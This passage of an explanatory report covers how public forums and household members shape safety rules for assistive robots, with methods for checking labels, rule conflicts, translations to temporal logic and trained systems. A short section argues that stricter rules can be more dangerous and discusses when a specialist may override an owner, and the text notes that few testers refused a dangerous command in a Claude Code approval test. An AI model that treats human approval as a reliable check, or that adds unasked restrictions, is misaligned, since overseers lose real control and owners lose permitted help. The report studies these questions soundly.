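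A 2023 extension offers an online version for people who can't or won't attend a workshop. In *Improving Public Engagement with Ethical Complexities of Assistive Robots*, Menon, Carta and colleagues argue that different groups may agree on principles such as privacy and safety but disagree about which should come first. They filmed five situations for people to judge alone. In one, a robot gives two people drinks of different sizes and says this is because their bodies have different needs. A small trial tested only whether the online tool was easy to use.

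### Discussion compared with a one-off survey

In November 2025, a deliberative forum brought together 503 people from the United States and India to discuss AI agents. Six companies took part, including Meta and Microsoft. Stanford FSI's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants received briefings, questioned experts and talked in small groups. A survey usually records what people think before they have looked into a question. Stanford CDDRL's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* argues that deliberation gives decision-makers more considered answers, because people first learn about the options and their drawbacks.

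Participants were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to these tasks if there were safeguards, such as asking the user for final approval. A survey with only the question "Should agents handle your money?" would not have revealed this condition. Neither Stanford's report nor Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, updated in March 2026, names a product that changed as a result. Stanford planned a second forum for later in 2026.

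The forum's findings also show how much can depend on the briefing. Participants might have put less trust in final approval if they had known how rarely people refused the dangerous command in Anthropic's test of Claude Code. Academics and non-profit organisations checked the forum's material for balance and accuracy, but such checks are better at catching slanted wording than omissions.

Organisers' examples can influence people too. The organisers of the 2023 vote started it with 21 example statements of their own, and nine of these reappear nearly word for word in the public's constitution. Huang and colleagues doubt that this affected the outcome much, since mainly the first voters would have seen the examples. Some also express views that people would probably have proposed anyway, such as opposition to torture. Running the vote again with different examples would have shown how much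 they affected the outcome.

In a group discussion, a confident speaker may also win people over without having better reasons. The 2023 version of EETAS could add to the pressure to agree, because a team earns two points for agreeing on what the robot should do, and a quiet member who holds out keeps her team from earning them. People who have talked together also no longer give independent answers. If one person convinces her team that lids never leak, five people may approve the same dangerous route.

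The people who take part may not be the ones at risk. Menon and colleagues point out that volunteers for technology trials tend to be young, male and highly educated, while many users of care robots will be old or frail. In one survey about social robots that they cite, only 5 per cent of respondents were over 55. Their online version could reach more old or frail people, but it has no discussion, and the organisers choose every situation and the principles at stake.

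Organisers can measure some of these effects. At a Meta forum on chatbots, which Stanford CDDRL helped to run, organisers recorded the views of 1,545 people in four countries before and after they deliberated. For Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, held in October 2025, organisers compared 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado with control groups, which helps to separate the effect of taking part from that of the month's news. Because a change of mind is not always an improvement, factual questions with known answers would help to show whether participants had learned anything. Surveying participants again a few weeks later would show whether their new views had lasted.

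## Checking safety statements before training

A family is small enough for an engineer to go back to each member and ask what they meant, and a few checks can show him what to ask about. Suppose a family has labelled 60 recorded trips, compared some of them with one another, and written five rules for its robot:

1. When someone in the living room asks for tea, bring it within five minutes. (Father)
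2. Never carry a hot drink into the living room while my daughter is there. (Mother)
3. After putting down a hot cup, stay beside it for ten minutes. (Mother)
4. If my daughter comes within a metre while you are holding a cup, stop at once. (Mother)
5. Never stand still in a doorway. (Grandmother, who cannot easily step round the robot)

### Asking again

The simplest check is to repeat some questions. A week later, the engineer shows the mother 12 of the 60 trips again, and she reverses two of her labels. If her lapses are independent, this implies that she departs from her settled view about 9 per cent of the time, so five or six of the 60 labels are probably lapses. Twelve repeats give only a rough estimate, and her true reversal rate could be anywhere from 2 to 48 per cent.

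Lapses are common enough to check for. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who were asked again three days later chose the same chatbot answer in only 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. But repeating a question won't reveal a mistake that someone makes every time, such as missing a worn grip that the recording doesn't show. Gold questions and Dawid and Skene's method can catch some of these mistakes.

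### Comparisons that go round in a circle

The mother has also compared three trips. Trip A passes her daughter very slowly at 60 centimetres, trip B passes faster at 80 centimetres, and trip C passes faster still at 100 centimetres. She calls A safer than B and B safer than C, because the slower trip looks calmer and an extra 20 centimetres seems too little to matter. But she calls C safer than A, because an extra 40 centimetres does matter to her.

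She was paying attention each time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that such cycles arise when different features determine different comparisons. No cost model can reproduce them, since A would need a lower cost than B, B than C, and C than A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves more generally that a model that gives each option one score can represent a set of preferences only if they contain no cycle.

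A program can easily find cycles, which also occur when AI systems do the judging. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), three language models that compared long answers produced cycles at rates between 4.7 and 15.3 per cent. But the absence of a cycle is weak evidence of care. Only two of the eight possible sets of answers to three comparisons are cycles, so someone who guesses at random will avoid a cycle three times out of four. An operator who consistently prefers the more dangerous trip will also never produce a cycle.

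*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a system that cleans large collections of comparisons by correcting conflicting ones or giving them less weight before training. With only one family, it is better to show the mother all three trips together and ask what she would give up for an extra 40 centimetres. The engineer would learn more from her answer than from the comparison he would otherwise have thrown away.

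### Rules that the robot cannot obey together

A solver is a program that takes a list of logical conditions and searches for a situation that meets them all. An engineer can use a solver to look for situations in which one rule requires what another forbids. For example, suppose the father asks for tea at 4.00 and the child plays in the living room until 4.06. Rule 1 requires the robot to bring the tea by 4.05, but rule 2 forbids the robot to enter the room until 4.06.

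Rules 4 and 5 can leave the robot with no permitted action. If the child comes within a metre while the robot is carrying a cup through a doorway, rule 4 forbids it to move and rule 5 forbids it to stand still.

The problems a solver finds depend on what it checks for. *Knox* (2026), which presents a checker for smart homes, first uses a solver to check whether at least one state of the home satisfies every safety rule. The family's rules would pass this check because the robot can sit in the kitchen all day. To find the trap in the doorway, the solver has to search for situations in which the robot gets stuck.

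*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that finds conflicts between rules of the form "when this happens, do that, unless an exception applies". Eight people, including an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist, wrote 233 rules for nine systems, among them a care robot and a robot that helps people to dress. They had already reviewed the rules by hand and agreed on them, yet the tool found 20 conflicts, taking less than a minute per system. Each conflict involved two or three rules and arose only in narrow circumstances, which people can easily overlook when reading a list of rules.

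The method misses some indirect conflicts. It also relies on the engineer to specify how events are related. If he records "bring tea" and "carry a hot drink" as two unrelated events, the solver will report no conflict between rules 1 and 2. The method cannot determine which rule should give way. Here, the father agrees to add "unless the child is in the room" to rule 1, and the grandmother adds "unless the child is within a metre" to rule 5.

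People can only make such repairs if they understand the solver's output. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to explain each conflict in plain words and suggest two repairs. Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology tested it. With the explanations, both groups fixed all four faulty rules, one in 12.5 minutes and the other in 25. Without them, each group fixed two of four before its 25 minutes ran out. This is encouraging, but there were only two groups, and both used the explanations first, so they may have been tired when they worked without them.

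### Translating a rule and checking the translation

The robot needs the family's rules in temporal logic. A correct translation of rule 3 would mean "always, if the robot puts down a hot cup, it stays beside the cup throughout the next ten minutes". A program could easily attach the time limit to the wrong part and produce "throughout the next ten minutes, if the robot puts down a hot cup, it is beside the cup". That version applies only for the first ten minutes after someone switches the rule on, and even then it lets the robot leave as soon as it lets go of the cup.

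In August 2026, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, presented a system that withholds translations it has reason to doubt. It works with any translator, as follows:

1. The system compares the instruction with earlier ones and withholds it if it is too unlike them.
2. The translator writes a formula.
3. A language model turns the formula back into English, and another scores how well the new sentence matches the original in logic, order of events, time limits and overall meaning.
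4. The translator repeats its work five times, and the system checks how many of the five formulas mean the same thing.
5. The system averages the results of steps 3 and 4 into a single doubt score, and returns the formula only if the score is low enough.

One of their examples has the same mistake as the faulty version of rule 3. The English sentence made from the formula scored 95 out of 100 for logic but only 40 for time limits, and the system withheld the translation.

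Steps 3 and 4 catch different errors. In the tests with time limits, 78 per cent of translations were wrong when the five versions disagreed. When all five agreed, 37.5 per cent were still wrong, because a translator can make the same mistake five times. Turning the formula back into English exposes some of these shared errors.

### How the system decides when to abstain

The cut-off for the doubt score comes from conformal prediction, a method for turning past examples into a guarantee about the next one. If an engineer ranks 99 past instructions by how unusual they are, a new instruction from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has a 1 per cent chance of being the most unusual. The method needs past examples of the same kind as the new one, but it doesn't need a theory of why translations fail.

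Conformal prediction usually returns a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95 per cent. A robot needs a single formula, so Wang and colleagues use a variant that limits how often the system accepts a wrong translation. They take n past translations that they know to be right or wrong, and choose the highest cut-off for which

(wrong translations accepted + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

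where α (alpha) is the error budget. With 200 past translations and a budget of 10 per cent, the cut-off may let through at most 19 wrong ones. The extra 1 in the formula allows for the new instruction, which might also be wrong.

Wang and colleagues tested three formal languages, each at three levels of difficulty. The table shows the results for a budget of 10 per cent. The last column is the budget divided by the share accepted.

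| Formal language and translator | Wrong without checks | Accepted (coverage) | Withheld (abstention) | Accepted translations that could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic with time limits, GPT-5.2 | 42–55% | 34.7% | 65.3% | up to 29% |
| Logic of objects and positions, specially trained model | 4–31% | 88.9% | 11.1% | up to 11% |
| Logic with order of events only, GPT-5.2 | 50–65% | 0% | 100% | none accepted |

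A 10 per cent error budget is a share of all instructions, including those the system withholds. When the system accepts only about a third of them, the accuracy of the accepted rules could be as low as 71 per cent, though an owner who hears of the budget may well assume it is 90 per cent. An accuracy of 71 per cent is clearly better than the unchecked translator's, but too low for a rule about hot tea that nobody will look at again.

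In all three languages, average error rates stayed within the budget, as guaranteed, apart from small excesses that chance could explain. Standard conformal prediction, which controls a different quantity, exceeded the budget in 13 of 18 tests with time limits. The high abstention rates are partly due to a weak translator, since an older model trained specially for this task had an error rate of only about 2 per cent.

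The guarantee weakens when new instructions differ from past ones. When Wang and colleagues set the cut-off at one level of difficulty and tested it at another, the share of wrong translations accepted rose to between 10.9 and 15.1 per cent. The check in step 1 brought four of the six combinations back under 10 per cent. A family's phrasing will probably differ from a benchmark's at least as much as those difficulty levels differ from each other.

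Some sentences have no single right translation. Wang and colleagues' test data contained 114 instructions that appeared more than once with conflicting formulas, each marked as correct. In such cases the engineer has to ask the owner what she meant, and abstention is useful because it prompts him to ask.

Even a perfect translation preserves any mistake in the request. If tea in the family's thick mugs can still scald after fifteen minutes, rule 3 lets the robot leave five minutes too early. The checks won't catch this. The formula, the English version and all five translations will match at ten minutes, because every step compares the formula with the mother's sentence and doesn't test how long the tea stays hot.

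### Replaying the rules on recorded trips

An engineer can check what the rules would do by running them over recordings of real trips and listing each moment when a rule would have changed the robot's behaviour. This quickly exposes rules that apply constantly or never. Reimann and colleagues corrected their motorway formulas, many of which had been trivially true. They then ran the corrected formulas on recorded traffic and detected nearly all of the dangerous situations.

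If rule 2 never takes effect in 200 recorded trips, the reason may be that technicians made the recordings while the child was at nursery. A hazard that arises once in 1,000 trips has an 82 per cent chance of not appearing in 200 recordings. Replay also can't show what would have happened if the robot had stopped where rule 4 required it to. The child might have lost interest, or she might have walked up to it and reached for the cup.

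### A trip the mother did not foresee

A solver can also search for behaviour that the rules allow but the family would not want. The engineer describes a harm, such as the child touching a hot cup, and the solver looks for a sequence of events in which the harm occurs and the robot breaks no rule. It might find this one:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4.00 | The child is in her bedroom, and the robot brings tea into the living room |
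| 4.01 | The robot puts the cup on the low table and stays beside it |
| 4.03 | The child comes in and walks to the table |
| 4.04 | She pulls the cup over while the robot stands next to her |

The robot has obeyed all five rules. Rule 2 covers carrying a drink into the room, but not a drink already there. Rule 4 applies only while the robot is holding a cup. Rule 3 keeps the robot beside the cup but doesn't require it to do anything, although the mother surely assumed it would guard the tea. She can correct the gap as soon as she sees it, for example by requiring the robot to lift the cup out of reach when her daughter comes in.

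People in the earlier experiments failed to look for this kind of example when they approved faulty rules. In Feng and colleagues' nine case studies, the solver found 38 gaps that the rule-writers accepted as real, with at least one in every system, and six that they dismissed. The rule-writers said the sequences of events helped them understand what their rules had missed. But they were also co-authors of the paper, and the study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how many more faults people find with such examples than without them.

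The solver can only search for harms that somebody has described. In *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026), a language model turned 20 general safety principles into rules for household robots. At least one rule applied to about 80 per cent of the 388 hidden hazards in a test collection. Nearly 80 hazards had no applicable rule, and a rule that applies may still fail to prevent the harm.

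### What a specialist can add

Stopping at once, as Rule 4 requires, can spill the tea, a physical hazard that no logical check would find. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a robot arm carrying water. When the arm's controller did not account for the movement of the liquid, the arm stopped in 0.73 seconds, but the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the controller accounted for it, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and the water tilted by 5.3 degrees.

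A household robot moving at 1 metre per second would need about 7 centimetres more for the gentler stop if it braked steadily over the same two times. A specialist could therefore keep the mother's limit of one metre and have the robot start braking slightly earlier. He would also need to test the robot with a full cup because, as Tsai and colleagues point out, a robot's usual stop may work perfectly with an empty container but throw liquid at someone when the container is full.

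A specialist could also improve rule 3. Tsai and colleagues argue that a robot should keep a restriction in force until evidence about the object itself shows it no longer applies. The robot could stay until a sensor shows that the cup is cool or empty, instead of waiting ten minutes. That would be safer with thick mugs and less of a nuisance with thin ones.

Specialists also miss hazards, because they cannot foresee every arrangement of objects in someone else's living room. Tsai and colleagues give the example of a lamp whose cord has caught on a glass pitcher, so that a robot moving the lamp would pull the pitcher off the table without touching it. They illustrate their proposal with imagined household scenes and do not measure how many hazards specialist review would catch.

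### When a specialist may overrule the owner

The specialist's case is strongest when the disagreement is about risk, R. The mother wants rule 4 to prevent burns, and a measurement shows that an abrupt stop could cause one. Changing the braking serves her purpose better than following the rule literally. He should still tell her, because she may know something that changes the answer, for example that her daughter likes to run at the robot from behind.

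His case is much weaker when the disagreement is about tolerance, τ. If the mother wants the robot to stay two metres away and he thinks one metre is enough, he has no measurement that could prove her wrong, and her caution mostly just delays the tea. He may still refuse a request that would reduce the child's protection below the minimum, which no user can lower.

A simple policy would let specialists tighten a rule without the owner's consent but not loosen it. This would guard against a manufacturer's specialist who relaxes rules because strict ones make the robot look slow. The policy fails when the stricter rule is more dangerous, as with a ban on picking up a mug near the child. If the owner still wants that ban after seeing how many burns each rule would cause, the specialist should overrule her only if the ban exposes the child to more risk than the minimum protection allows.

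The robot also has to distinguish these people from everyone else who speaks to it. Tsai and colleagues argue that a homeowner's restriction, a guest's request and a warning label should not carry the same authority, even though all three may reach the robot as words. If a guest asks for tea in a hurry, the robot can treat the request as a task but not as permission to ignore rule 2. A specialist's correction should also apply only to what it corrects, so a change to the braking leaves the mother's other rules unchanged.

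### Testing the trained system

Training on well-checked statements can still produce an unsafe system. A method from June 2025 called HC-RLHF, presented in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, therefore adds a final test. It sets aside part of the data, trains a model on the rest under a deliberately strict cost limit, and then measures the model's costs on the part it set aside. It accepts the model only if an upper bound on the average cost is at or below zero:

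U = average cost + t × s / √m ≤ 0

Here, m is the number of test cases, s is the standard deviation of their costs, and t is a number from a statistical table. The value of t grows with the confidence required. If the model fails, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

Suppose a robot's average cost is −0.3 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the engineer wants 90 per cent confidence. With 100 test trips, t is 1.29 and U is −0.11, so he accepts the robot. With only 25 trips and the same average, t is 1.32 and U is +0.10, so he rightly rejects the robot for lack of evidence.

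The experiments used chatbots, with an accepted failure rate of 10 per cent. In 30 runs, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the safety limit. Another test set five increasingly strict limits, with a single run for each result. HC-RLHF met all five, and Safe RLHF failed the two strictest. A language model also compared 100 pairs of answers from the two methods. It judged HC-RLHF's answer less harmful in 46 per cent of pairs and Safe RLHF's in 29 per cent, and rated the rest as ties.

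Like Safe RLHF's limit, the bound applies only to the average cost, so a robot can satisfy it and still make occasional dangerous trips. HC-RLHF also trains its cost model on comparisons alone, which leave the zero point undetermined. For a household robot, an engineer should add labels, as Safe RLHF does, before relying on this test.

### Three hundred trips without a violation

An engineer can avoid some of these problems by counting violations instead of averaging costs. If the robot breaks a rule on a share p of its trips, the chance of seeing no violations in 300 independent trips is (1 − p)^300. When p is 1 per cent, this is 0.99^300, or 4.9 per cent. The chance is even lower when p is higher, so an engineer who sees no violations in 300 trips can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent.

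As a rule of thumb, the limit is 3 divided by the number of clean trips. If the mother accepts one spill in 1,000 trips, the engineer needs about 3,000 trips without a spill. By the same reasoning, HC-RLHF's 30 clean runs support a failure rate below 9.5 per cent, only just under the 10 per cent promised for the method.

The trips have to be independent and resemble the ones the robot will make later. If the 300 trips consist of ten situations that the robot repeats identically 30 times each, they amount to ten tests, and the limit rises from 1 per cent to 26 per cent. Trying several robots and keeping one that passes also weakens the result. If five robots each have a violation rate of 1 per cent, there is a 22 per cent chance that at least one will pass by luck.

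The calculation also assumes that somebody recognises every violation. If the mother notices only a share d of them, 300 trips without a reported violation show only that d × p is below 1 per cent, so the upper limit on p is 1 per cent divided by d.

| Share of violations she notices | Highest violation rate consistent with 300 "clean" trips |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 13.6%, the share of testers who refused the dangerous command in Claude Code | 7% |
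| None, because the recording doesn't show the hazard | No limit |

HC-RLHF's bound has the same weakness. If lenient labels make every learned cost 0.5 too low, then U is also 0.5 too low. More test cases will not correct this, because they shrink only the term with √m. A difference in tolerance has a similar effect. Even if three hundred trips all satisfy the father's limit of half a metre, the grandmother might call any number of them unsafe.

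The engineer can detect spills without labels by weighing the cup before and after each test trip. A scale will register a few drops that everyone watching missed, but the family still has to say how close the robot may come.
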